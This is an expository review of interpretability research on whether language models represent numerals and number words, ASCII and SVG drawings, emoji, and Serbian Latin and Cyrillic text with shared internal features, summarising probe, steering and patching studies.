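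The result does not establish where in the network the model connects the word with the numeral. Wu and colleagues intervened at layer 25 in Llama-3 (78% of the way through the network) and layer 30 in Llama-2 (94%), so very few layers remained to turn a word into a numeral. The difference between the output vectors for "three" and "two" may simply point the same way as the difference between those for "3" and "2". Wu and colleagues recognised this risk, so they took the difference from hidden states instead. But a hidden state that late, in a model about to write "three", may already resemble the output vector for "three". Repeating the experiment at layer 14 would be more informative about the middle of the network.

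The final "+1" is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model's earlier output affects what it writes next, so after "4=1+2", any model that can do simple arithmetic would tend to add "+1", whatever caused the "2".

For code, Wu and colleagues used the output vectors of "start" and "end" to push Llama-2 from "range(n)" towards the longer "range(0, n)", which does the same thing. This worked in up to 67% of 159 cases, at layer 17 (53% of the way through the model). Similarity between output vectors is a less likely explanation for this result, because "start" minus "end" is unlikely to resemble the difference between "0" and whatever expression the programmer used. They also changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text with the English words "Good" and "Bad", about as effectively as with words in those languages. In Chameleon, they replaced the vectors for one colour in an image with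 those of another colour's name. In over 80% of 48 cases at the best layer, the model named the substituted colour and still named the unchanged colour correctly. A similar intervention on animal sounds shifted another model's answers about whether the animal was a mammal.

### The operator by itself

These experiments provide much less evidence about "+" and "plus" than about numbers. Wu and colleagues translated "5+3" into "five plus three", which changed the numbers and the operator together, so the result does not show how much the operator contributed. A direct test would compare "5 + 3" with "5 plus 3" and check whether the vector at "+" is closer to the vector at "plus" than to those at "minus" or "times".

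*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) compares equations with ordinary text in five languages. A classifier that separates the two might only be detecting digits and letters, so the study also includes the same equations in English and Chinese words, such as "two times two minus three equals?". It adds questions with numerical answers that need no calculation, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. In mixed items, a phrase like "the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign" replaces a numeral before "-1=?". These materials can separate the effect of calculating from the effect of written form. However, they test whole equations, and a model could treat two equations alike without having one representation for "+" and "plus".

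### How a number can sit on circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives a more exact idea of what the shared representation of numbers might look like. The paper starts with models' arithmetic errors. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, Llama 3 8B was more likely to give an answer like 633 or 823, with one digit wrong, than a near miss like 831 or 834. Near misses should be more common if a model stores numbers as points along a line. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100.

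Levy and Geva proposed that the model represents each digit separately, as a point on a circle. A digit t has the position

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 36°, and 9 is next to 0. The number 22 has a 2 in both places. Each 2 sits at 72°, at the point (0.31, 0.95), but on a different circle, one for tens and one for units. Changing a digit moves only its own point:

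| Number | Tens circle | Units circle |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 72°, (0.31, 0.95) | 72°, (0.31, 0.95) |
| 27 | 72°, (0.31, 0.95) | 252°, (−0.31, −0.95) |
| 32 | 108°, (−0.31, 0.95) | 72°, (0.31, 0.95) |

The circles for the tens and units digits use separate directions of the internal vector, so the two 2s in 22 do not get mixed up. To read a digit, a probe converts the vector into the two coordinates of a point, finds the point's angle and divides it by 36°. If the units probe gives the slightly inaccurate point (0.4, 0.9), the angle is about 66°. Dividing by 36° gives 1.83, which still rounds to 2.

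Levy and Geva trained such probes on 1,800 numerals up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over layers from 3 upwards, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases were no more than about 20% accurate, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole value was correct less than 1% of the time. Both models learned to encode digits separately, even though their tokenizers treat numbers differently. Mistral's splits "375" into three digits, while Llama's has one token for each number up to 999, so nothing in Llama's input shows that "375" contains a 7.

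The model appears to use this code, at least in part. At layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and had the model complete "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. An earlier method that treats number value as a straight line gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. Most of the circle edits still missed the exact number, so the model may also store the number in another form, or may already have copied some of it elsewhere by layer 3.

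### From numerals to number words

Levy and Geva report the test most relevant to "seven" and "7" in an appendix to the same paper. They took the probes trained only on numerals and, without further training, applied them to the words "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy peaked at 68.6%, or 35 of the 51 words, at layer 14 of 32 (44% of the way through the model). Guessing among the 51 numbers would get about one right.

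This is direct evidence of a shared representation, because probes trained only on numerals correctly decoded most of the number words at layer 14. Numerals were already decodable around layer 3, so number words may take on this representation in later layers, although one peak in one model is weak evidence for that. The accuracy is also uncertain because only 51 words were tested. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and choosing the best of 32 layers probably inflates the estimate slightly.

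The simplest possibility is that the other 16 words failed because numerals and words share only part of their representation. But the probes could also fail on words whose representations encode the right digits.

Length may be one cause. "Twenty-two" takes several tokens and the probe reads only the last, so attention has to carry information about "twenty" to that token. Models can do this for numerals. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* reports that, in a small Llama model, the second-to-last token of a long numeral could be read from the representation of the last with 99% accuracy. If models do this less well for words, the probe should tend to get the tens digit wrong and the units digit right, but Levy and Geva do not break down the errors.

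A constant shift between words and numerals could also cause errors in these probes. If all the words were 0.8 further along the first coordinate than the numerals, a units digit of 2 would move from (0.31, 0.95) to (1.11, 0.95), its angle would drop to about 41°, and the probe would decode it as 1.

Probes can lose accuracy even when the written form stays the same. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found that probes trained on templated sums worked poorly on numerals in ordinary sentences, although probes trained on ordinary sentences handled both. A fairer comparison would therefore place "three" and "3" in the same sentences. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) presents the numbers 1 to 9 as digits and as English words in sentences about order, size, parity and other properties, such as "The number after two is three", and takes the vector at the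 number. It also inserts each number into chunks of Wikipedia text, where it has no mathematical role, so the two forms can be compared both when a task depends on the number and when it does not.

Levy and Geva did not repeat their digit-flipping experiment on number words, so their result shows that the shared code can be read at layer 14, but not that the model needs it to understand "twenty-two" or to convert it into "22".

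Behavioural tests also offer clues, although they do not identify a layer. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared numerals of up to four digits with their spelled-out forms in text embedding models, which turn a passage into one vector for uses such as search. Most models did slightly better with words, but accuracy was low for both. The study suggests that number words may preserve more information because they usually consist of tokens already in the vocabulary.

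Language models can struggle to compare numbers written in different notations, even when both are numerals. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on such comparisons, including some with scientific notation. The models were right only 50 to 64% of the time before extra training, and 84 to 96% afterwards. Adding a training objective that rewarded making the numbers readable from the model's internal representations improved five of the six further, with Mistral 7B rising from 95.7 to 99.3%. Models whose first three layers gave better probe results also tended to answer more accurately. This correlation does not establish that better early representations cause the higher accuracy, and number words could behave differently.

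### The same code in other layers and models

Later work found the circular code in more models, though mostly for numerals. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* used a probe made of waves with different periods, such as the ten-step digit circle. The study tested six models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families on numbers in recipes, medical codes, dates and mathematical text. In most cases, the probe recovered more than 90% of the numbers it had not been trained on. In all six models, a probe trained on every layer but one was almost perfect on the layer left out, unless that was the first or last.

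The same study includes a small test of the words "one" to "ten". A probe trained on nine of the words identified the remaining word in 5 to 8 of the ten cases, depending on the model. Number words therefore have some regular order. But the probe was trained only on words, so the test does not show that this order matches the order of numerals. The same kind of probe did better on the months, identifying 11 of 12 in every model.

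Fu and colleagues found repeating patterns in the embeddings of numerals in models from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, but they did not examine the embeddings of number words. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same periods, although a classifier could not use those counts to identify a number's last digit.

To test how much the surrounding words matter, researchers trained a model on text in which they had replaced each run of numbers with one from another document. The numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer matched the words around them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score for identifying the last digit fell from 85.4 to 28.8. Since "seven" and "7" often have similar neighbours, learning from surrounding words might also help make their representations similar, but this experiment did not test that.

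The code also depends on how people write numbers. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the numbers formed groups of 3, 5 and 15, rather than the groups of 2, 5 and 10 seen in base 10. A number word and its numeral may therefore share a representation of decimal digits as much as one of quantity. English number words mostly follow the decimal system too. "Twenty-two" names both digits in order, but "twelve" does not, so comparing such words would be a good way to distinguish shared digits from shared quantity.

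*Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared prompts that make a model calculate a number with prompts that ask it to repeat one, such as 43. At layer 43, the internal states for repeated numbers had an average cosine similarity of 0.690 with the pattern from arithmetic, slightly above the 0.655 between different samples of arithmetic. This supports the idea that the model has a common internal state for a number it is about to write, whether it calculated the number or repeated it. The repeat prompts used numerals, so the result applies to "forty-three" only by analogy.

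The number in the input and the number in the answer can become visible in different layers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign in sums such as "327+471=". A plot showed no clear separation by the first digit of the answer at layer 15 of 26 (58%), but the digits formed a circle by layer 25 (96%). Levy and Geva could read the digits of an input number from layer 3 of Llama 3 8B. The link between "seven" and "7" may therefore appear much deeper when measured in the model's answer than when measured at the word in the question.

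### When digits are not a number

A string of digits often does not stand for a quantity, although everything above assumes that it does. For example, "911" is "nine hundred eleven" in words when it means the number and "nine one one" when it means the American emergency line, so one symbol has two concept words.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested how far models mix treating numerals as numbers with treating them as strings. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, then compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The first was numerical distance, scaled so that the same difference counts for less between larger numbers. The second was edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one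 string into the other, so 100 and 200 are only one edit apart.

Numerical distance and edit distance together explained about 73% of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone explained 61%, and edit distance alone explained 21%. Marking the inputs as strings with Python's "str()" raised the share for edit distance to 31%, and marking them as integers with "int()" lowered it to 16%. So the models still treated numbers partly as strings even when the prompt marked them as integers.

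The mixture also appeared inside Llama-3.1-8b. At layer 25 of 32 (78%), Marjieh and colleagues trained one probe to predict numerical distance and another to predict edit distance. The numerical-distance probe's output correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with numerical distance.

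The digit code may also partly explain this, since 785 and 685 share their last two digits and therefore two of their three circles. On a circle, 6 is next to 7 and far from 2, so 685 should be closer to 785 than 285 is. But by edit distance, 685 and 285 are equally close to 785, because each differs from it by one character. Comparing such pairs would help to show whether a model treats the digits as arbitrary characters or as values.

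The confusion can lead to wrong answers. In one problem, Marjieh and colleagues told models that a compound was needed at 785 parts per million and had them choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. Llama-3.1-8b wrongly chose the number with more matching digits in 37% of such three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones. The larger Llama-3.1-70b did so in 11% and 19%, and GPT-4o in less than 1% of each. All three models are from 2024. Marjieh and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might avoid the error by working through the subtraction.

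The context around the numeral matters when comparing "785" with "seven hundred eighty-five". A low similarity might mean that the model doesn't connect the two forms, or that it represents "785" as a code or a label in that particular sentence.

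## Do emoji and drawings made of characters activate the same features as the words?

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found features in its Claude models that respond both to words such as "eye" and to the matching parts of drawings made of text characters. No character in these drawings stands for the pictured thing by itself, so what it depicts depends on the context. There is much less evidence for emoji, and no published study appears to have compared them with their concept words layer by layer.

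### A face in four lines

ASCII art is a picture made of ordinary keyboard characters. A simple face takes four lines:

```
  ______
 / @  @ \
 \ \__/ /
  ------
```

The two "@" signs are the eyes, although "@" is more often part of an email address and does not itself mean "eye". The backslash appears three times, as the right side of the forehead, the left side of the jaw and the left corner of the mouth.

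On a screen, the left eye is directly above the left corner of the mouth. A language model receives the drawing as one sequence, in which those two characters are ten places apart, counting the line break, and they would be further apart in a wider drawing. The tokenizer may also merge neighbouring spaces and punctuation marks, so the number of tokens between two characters doesn't reliably indicate their relative positions on the screen.

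SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is code that lists shapes and their coordinates for a browser to draw. A face again takes four lines, leaving out the canvas size and line style:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="gold"/>
<circle cx="36" cy="42" r="4"/>
<circle cx="64" cy="42" r="4"/>
<path d="M 32 60 Q 50 80 68 60"/>
```

The large circle is the head, the small ones are the eyes and the path is the mouth. "cx" and "cy" give a circle's centre and "r" its radius, and heights are measured down from the top. The mouth runs from (32, 60) to (68, 60) and bends towards (50, 80). This type of curve goes halfway to the point it bends towards, so its middle is at height 70, ten units below the corners, and the face smiles. Changing 80 to 60 would flatten the mouth, and 40 would make it a frown. No token here means "eye" or "smile". The eyes are labelled "circle", just as the head is, and the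 smile depends on an ordinary number, "80".

### An eye feature that needs a face

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, had Claude generate smiley faces in both formats. They removed every comment that described the picture, then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were active in Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Claude model. One feature was active on the eyes in both faces and on prose about eyes in several languages. This is direct evidence that a concept word and a symbol share part of their representation. They found similar features for mouths, ears, and whole dogs and cats, in models ranging from Haiku 3.5 to the more capable Sonnet 4.5.

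The eye feature became active only when the preceding text had set up a face, so an "@" by itself was not enough. In ASCII art, the feature needed an underscore, the slashes of a forehead and two "@" signs. In SVG, a circle for the head was enough. When the researchers moved the eyes of a complete face above everything else, the feature was no longer active on them.

This is expected, because attention draws only on earlier positions and the lines that would identify the eyes now come later. The test also rules out the embedding of "@" as the place where the connection is made, since it is the same in a face and in an email address. At least one attention layer has to bring in the outline before the model can represent this "@" as an eye, whereas part of the link between "seven" and "7" may exist before the first layer.

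Reordering a more complex drawing gave less clear results. Tarng and colleagues ran an SVG dog through the base version of Sonnet 4.5, the model before its training as an assistant. The model's features for eyes, mouth and nose were most active on the correct parts of the dog, and were also active on the ASCII face. When they rearranged the four lines of code for the dog's eyes, only the circle they had moved to the top, above the torso, activated the eye feature less. The other circles still activated it, but so did the ears and nose.

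A feature for mouths and lips was most active on the curve of the dog's left jowl. After the researchers moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes, the feature was most active on the red collar, a rounded rectangle, and remained active on the bell. In another dog, drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes in the code and activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after the eyes.

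These features may therefore partly track what usually comes next in a drawing of an animal. After a head, the next small circles are probably eyes, and after the eyes, the next rounded shape could well be a mouth. Shape seems to matter too, because the mouth feature was slightly active at the start of the tail's code but became inactive when the coordinates began.

The effect of superficial details is less clear. Tarng and colleagues list the colour of the circles, the number of characters in each ASCII line and the size of the SVG canvas among the cues that affect the eye feature in Haiku 3.5. But they also describe the features in both models as resilient to changes in colour and radius, and they give no measurements that would reconcile the two statements.

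### Recognising a smile and drawing one

The eye feature is a recognising feature because it becomes active when the input contains an eye. Tarng and colleagues also found producing features, which they compare to motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive muscles. They identified these features by the tokens each one makes the model more likely to write. One of them, "say smile", is active on tokens that the word "smile" often follows. In the ASCII face, it became active before the mouth.

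A model could have a feature that recognises smiles but plays no part in drawing them. To test whether features can affect drawing, the researchers gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a smiley face made of four unlabelled shapes, and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model almost copied the face but placed the smile slightly lower. The researchers then steered the model with different features.

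Subtracting the "say smile" feature gave the face a frown, and subtracting it at about half that strength gave the face a straight mouth. Subtracting the feature also turned the smile in an ASCII face into a frown. Adding the "say cat" feature produced ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and adding "say wrinkles" produced wrinkles. The new drawings kept the bold colours and round shapes of the original.

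The team had found these features by looking for ones that were active on plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats. The same features changed the content of drawings, which is causal evidence for a connection between word and symbol. This result also avoids a weakness in Wu and colleagues' experiments with numerals, where the output vectors for "three" and "3" might have resembled each other. The output vector for "smile" is unlikely to resemble those for the coordinates that curve a mouth upwards, so later layers probably have to turn the concept into coordinates.

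The meaning of the "say smile" direction is less clear. Subtracting it made the model draw a frown rather than leave out the mouth. The direction may run from unhappy mouths to happy ones. Or the model may have been copying a face that needed some kind of mouth, and a frown was the most likely alternative once a smile became less likely.

Tarng and colleagues found that features that produce a concept worked better for steering than features that recognise it. So even if the word "smile" and a drawn smile activate the same recognising feature, the model may use a different feature to draw the smile. How closely the word and symbol match could then depend on whether the model is reading or writing, and perhaps the layers where they match best could too.

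The published steering results are a few successful examples, with no success rate or comparison with random directions of the same strength. Steering worked for only some of the features. The study is a short note in a collection of early results, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like informal remarks at a lab meeting. The note also does not count how many features for eyes in prose remain inactive on drawings, so the shared features could be most of the eye-related features or a small minority.

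Its evidence about layers is limited too. The researchers trained the autoencoders on a middle layer, which the note does not identify by number. The study shows that the connection is readable in that layer but does not rule it out in others. The researchers did not study how the features become active, so the shared representation could have formed several layers earlier. They also did not remove the eye feature to see whether the model can recognise an eye without it.

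### Why models still misread ASCII art

Test results suggest that a model with features for eyes, mouths and whole animals may still fail to recognise most ASCII drawings. For *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 concepts, and had models choose the right name from four options. The table shows the models' accuracy when given each drawing as characters and when given it as a picture.

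| | Characters | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3% | 40.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

Three people who each answered 100 of the questions averaged 98.3%. If the models identified some of the drawings and answered at random on the rest, their scores for characters imply that GPT-5 identified about 41% of the drawings and Claude Opus 4 about 8%. Current models may do considerably better, since the newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17 percentage points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

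The table does not include Haiku 3.5 or Sonnet 4.5, the models with the shared eye feature, but it does include Claude Opus 4, which came out between them. If Opus 4 has a similar feature, that feature would help little with these questions, because the wrong options come from the same group of concepts as the right one. The choice might be between a dog, a cat, a horse and a rabbit, which all have eyes. To choose correctly, the model has to combine several parts and their positions. Tarng and colleagues also worked mostly with drawings that Claude had generated, which may be easier for a Claude model to interpret than the work of many different artists.

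GPT-5 could name most of the drawings when it saw them as pictures, so it usually knew the concept and understood the question. It was much less reliable at identifying the concept from the characters.

Jia and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer makes character drawings hard for models to recognize. In one small drawing of a dog, it grouped neighbouring characters into 13 tokens, which broke up the vertical alignment. Models given drawings as characters also did better on short ones, where a few adjacent characters can contain most of the distinctive shape. Jia and colleagues suggest that models associate such strings with concepts. This would link the symbol to the word, but a model could form that link without representing the picture's layout.

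The open model Qwen3-8B scored 28.3% before extra training and 26.2% after training on drawings with the correct answers. When the training data also included explanations written by GPT-5, it scored 35.7%. Jia and colleagues think this training taught the model to break drawings into memorised fragments and recombine them, and they doubt that it improved the model's grasp of layout.

Models that did well on *ASCIIEval* also tended to do well on a test of drawing code, with a correlation of 0.85. The same ability might help with both formats, as the shared features in Claude would suggest. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, which could produce the correlation without any shared ability.

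*ASCII-Bench*, another benchmark, has 5,315 labelled drawings. It used them to test CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as comparable vectors. Cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors separated most categories of drawing no better than chance, except for categories whose drawings had very similar vectors. CLIP processes images, so this result applies to the internals of a language model only by analogy. It does show that a representation that works well for ordinary pictures can fail on pictures made of characters.

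### Emoji and their names

An emoji is more like a numeral than like an ASCII drawing, because it has its own code and an official name, such as "OK hand". Tokenizers still split many emoji into several tokens. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) reports that emoji with skin tones average about 4 tokens in Gemma 2 and 10 in Llama 3.2, and that one emoji takes 26 in Mistral 7B. Attention has to combine these tokens, as it does for long number words.

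The same study comes closest to a controlled comparison of emoji and words. Li and colleagues ran each emoji and its text description separately through seven models, took the vector at the last token in the final layer, and measured the distance between the two vectors. For default yellow emoji, the distances correspond to cosine similarities of 0.39 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and practically zero in Qwen2 1.5B. In both the Gemma and Llama families, the largest model gave the closest match.

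The models may still connect emoji with their descriptions despite these low scores. The comparison has no baseline of unrelated descriptions, so even 0.30 could be well above the score for a mismatched pair. The final layer is also a poor place to measure similarity, because its vectors are used to predict the next token. The token after an emoji may differ from the token after its description, so their final vectors could differ even if their middle-layer vectors were similar.

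Adding a skin tone raised the similarity from 0.30 to between 0.41 and 0.43 in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered it in Gemma 2 9B, where the default yellow matched best. The results depended on the measure too. Li and colleagues also calculated how closely all the token vectors of an emoji could be matched with those of its description, and on that measure the largest Llama model did slightly worse than the smallest. They were studying bias between skin tones, which these comparisons can address without showing where the model connects an emoji with its description.

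Gong (2026), in *Geometric Patterns of Meaning*, plotted emoji and words from text embedding models in two dimensions. Emoji and words occupied separate areas in the plot for Sentence-BERT, an older model. In the plot for the newer Qwen3-8B, the fire emoji was next to "fire" and the Chinese character for it, and the water emoji was near the words for water. This suggests that some models place emoji and words close together, but a two-dimensional plot can distort the distances between vectors. Gong judged the plots by eye and examined only the models' final output vectors.

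There is no seahorse emoji, but GPT-5, Claude and other chatbots tend to insist that there is when a user asks for one. Theia Vogel investigated this in an essay featured in *llms and the seahorse emoji*. According to an explanation relayed in the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model writes an emoji by building a vector that combines the concept with the emoji form, roughly "seahorse" plus "emoji". The final step can only choose from tokens in the vocabulary, none of which matches this vector.

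If that is right, the model has a general way to go from a concept word to an emoji, and it works even when the emoji does not exist and so cannot have appeared in training. The explanation is plausible, but the odd replies alone do not confirm it, because the models may just have learned the mistake from the many people who believe that the emoji exists.

### Looking for emoji among decoded words

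Studies on other subjects sometimes list the tokens decoded from a model's internal vectors, and an emoji in such a list would be indirect evidence that the model connects it with a word. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game in which each version gave hints about one secret word but never wrote it. The word was also absent from the training conversations and the prompts.

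When the secret word was "smile", the logit lens gave it the highest probability at around layers 30 to 37 of 42 (71 to 88% of the way through the model). At layer 32, a sparse autoencoder feature for "smile" was also active on many of the hint's tokens. The word was therefore readable in fairly deep layers, although the lens may have missed it in earlier ones.

The reported scores cover only the secret words, not the matching emoji. Cywiński and colleagues took the token with the highest average probability at layer 32 as the lens's prediction. Across 20 words, with 10 prompts each, this prediction was correct in 16.5% of cases. If a smiling emoji had ranked first, it would have counted as wrong. The models are public, so other researchers could check how highly the matching emoji rank, at least those with their own token.

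In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found a heart among the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors made more likely. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's internal vectors over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. They then used the logit lens to see which tokens each emotion vector made more likely.

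Sofroniew and colleagues list the top five tokens for each of 12 emotion vectors. The list for the "loving" vector, taken about two-thirds of the way through the model, includes "loved", "treasure" and "♥", an older text character that many devices also display as an emoji. This is direct evidence that one direction in the model promotes both a symbol and words for the same concept, but it is only one case, as "♥" is the only pictorial symbol among the 60 tokens. The absence of a smiling face from the list for "happy" means little, because the lens cannot show an emoji that consists of several tokens.

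The list also covers only what the model is likely to write. To learn whether reading "♥" activates the "loving" vector, researchers would have to give the model the symbol and see whether the vector becomes more active. In a similar test with numerals in the study, changing only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol changed how active the emotion vectors were, so they can respond to what a symbol means in context. Researchers could run a comparable test by replacing "love" with "♥" in an otherwise unchanged message.

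The results for the heart and for "smile" come from fairly deep layers, but the researchers chose those layers for purposes unrelated to emoji. The heart that appears beside "loved" two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 could also appear at a different depth in another model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) replicated the emotion findings in two open models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, and concluded that similar representations can arise through different computational paths, which affects the choice of layer to examine.

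## Does a word keep one representation when it is written in another language or script?

A word in another script is a more regular symbol than an emoji or a drawing, because a fixed rule turns one form into the other. Serbian is an especially clear example because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so "seven" is "sedam" or "седам", and "eye" is "oko" or "око". The two forms of "eye" look almost the same in print, but computers store Latin and Cyrillic letters under different codes, so tokenizers give the two forms different tokens.

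The letters of the Serbian Cyrillic and Latin alphabets match almost exactly. Latin "lj", "nj" and "dž" each stand for one Cyrillic letter, except in a few words such as "injekcija" (injection), where "n" and "j" are separate letters. A program can therefore convert Serbian text from Cyrillic to Latin, changing only the script. If a model represents the two versions differently, the cause must be the script itself or how often the model saw each script in training.

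### One sentence in two alphabets

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used Serbian to test whether a model's features follow meaning or spelling. The material was 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Google Translate produced the Cyrillic versions, and a program converted them to Latin. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, listed the sparse autoencoder features active at the last token, and measured their Jaccard overlap. The averages over all models and tested layers were:

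- 0.58 for the same sentence in the two scripts
- 0.47 for a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other
- 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts
- 0.19 for unrelated sentences in Serbian and English

The 0.47 makes memorisation a less likely explanation, because a website may publish the same sentence in both scripts but will rarely pair a sentence in one script with a rewording in the other. Many of the sentences presumably end in a full stop, which is the same token in both scripts. Unrelated sentences would share that token too, so it cannot explain the difference between 0.58 and the baseline of 0.28.

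The average hides a large change with model size:

| Gemma 3 model | Same sentence, two scripts | Unrelated sentences, two scripts | Paraphrase, same script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The overlap for identical sentences rises from 0.50 to 0.65, but its margin over unrelated sentences grows much more, from about 0.08 to 0.44. In the smallest model, any two Serbian sentences would therefore show most of the overlap found between scripts. Karne's conclusion that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing holds from 4B upwards, but in the 270M model changing the script alters them more.

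Thirty sentences is a small sample, and Karne tested only three or four layers per model and averaged over them. Karne also compared whole sentences, read at their last token, so the result is only indirect evidence that "oko" and "око" share a representation.

A follow-up, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, June 2026), used 300 professionally translated sentences, had native speakers check the paraphrases, and covered every layer of the 27B model. Mean overlap was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for a Serbian sentence and its Russian translation, both in Cyrillic. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which differ in script, language and wording, still had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

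The rise from 0.65 to 0.73 for the 27B model does not mean much, because the second study used autoencoders with a quarter as many features and a different sparsity setting. Llama-3.1-8B, with another set of autoencoders, scored 0.48 on the change of script. The ordering is more informative than the values. But Serbian and Russian are closely related, and a more distant pair of languages might well score below 0.50.

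### Features that miss one alphabet

Tests at every layer also showed roughly how the overlap changes with depth. The overlap between scripts stayed high through most of the network and dropped sharply near the output, while the overlap between Serbian and Russian declined throughout the second half. The overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

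The difference between the alphabets appeared earlier in individual features than in the overall overlap. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described a topic, then counted how often they were inactive on the Serbian version. At layer 16 of 62 (26%), they were inactive in 20.8% of cases in Latin script and 21.3% in Cyrillic. By layer 53 (85%), the rates were 25.6% in Latin and 34.6% in Cyrillic. The rate for English paraphrases fell from 14.8% to 7.3% between the same two layers.

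One feature at layer 40, labelled "mice", was active on a sentence about four-month-old mice in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. The model may still have recognised the mice in Cyrillic, because Karne read the features only at the end of the sentence, and a more general feature for animals could have replaced the missing one.

The labels are not fully reliable either. When Karne checked 60 misses by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. But poor labels should affect both alphabets about equally, so they do not easily explain why Cyrillic does worse.

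How often each script appears in the training data might affect whether a word keeps one representation across scripts. Karne cites estimates that Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and that about 70% of Serbian usage online is in Latin script. The two alphabets are equivalent for a reader of Serbian, but a model has probably been trained on much more Serbian text in Latin script than in Cyrillic.

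Neither study tested whether the model uses the features that the two scripts share.

### Translating with another word's vector

An older experiment, from November 2024, provides causal evidence, though for translation rather than a change of script alone. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations and one more word to translate. In a typical pair, one prompt asked for "book" from German into Italian, and the other asked for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs. The answer depended on the layer:

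- Before layer 12 of 32 (38%), the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- Between layer 12 and about layer 16 (50%), it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- From about layer 16 onwards, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

At the position where the answer appears, the model therefore encoded the output language a few layers before the concept. This order may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual recall found the opposite.

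They then replaced the vectors at the word to be translated, from a chosen layer upwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, although neither prompt was a request for that translation. This could be because the model has one representation of "book" for all languages, or because it has a German "book" and a separate procedure for each pair of languages.

To distinguish these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over several languages. Suppose the vector for concept C in language ℓ is the sum of a concept part and a language part, z_C + z_ℓ. The average over k languages is then

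z_C + (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k)/k

Averaging the representations of "book" across languages leaves the concept part intact but blurs the language parts together. If the model had a separate representation of "book" for each language, the average should instead be a confusing mixture.

The average combined vectors for words in German, Dutch, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, which together use three scripts. Llama 2 translated the averaged vector into Chinese more reliably than a vector from a single language, and five other models also improved. Averaging over different prompts for the same language pair did not help, so the benefit seems to come from combining languages. Llama 2 could also write a definition from an averaged vector about as well as from the word itself.

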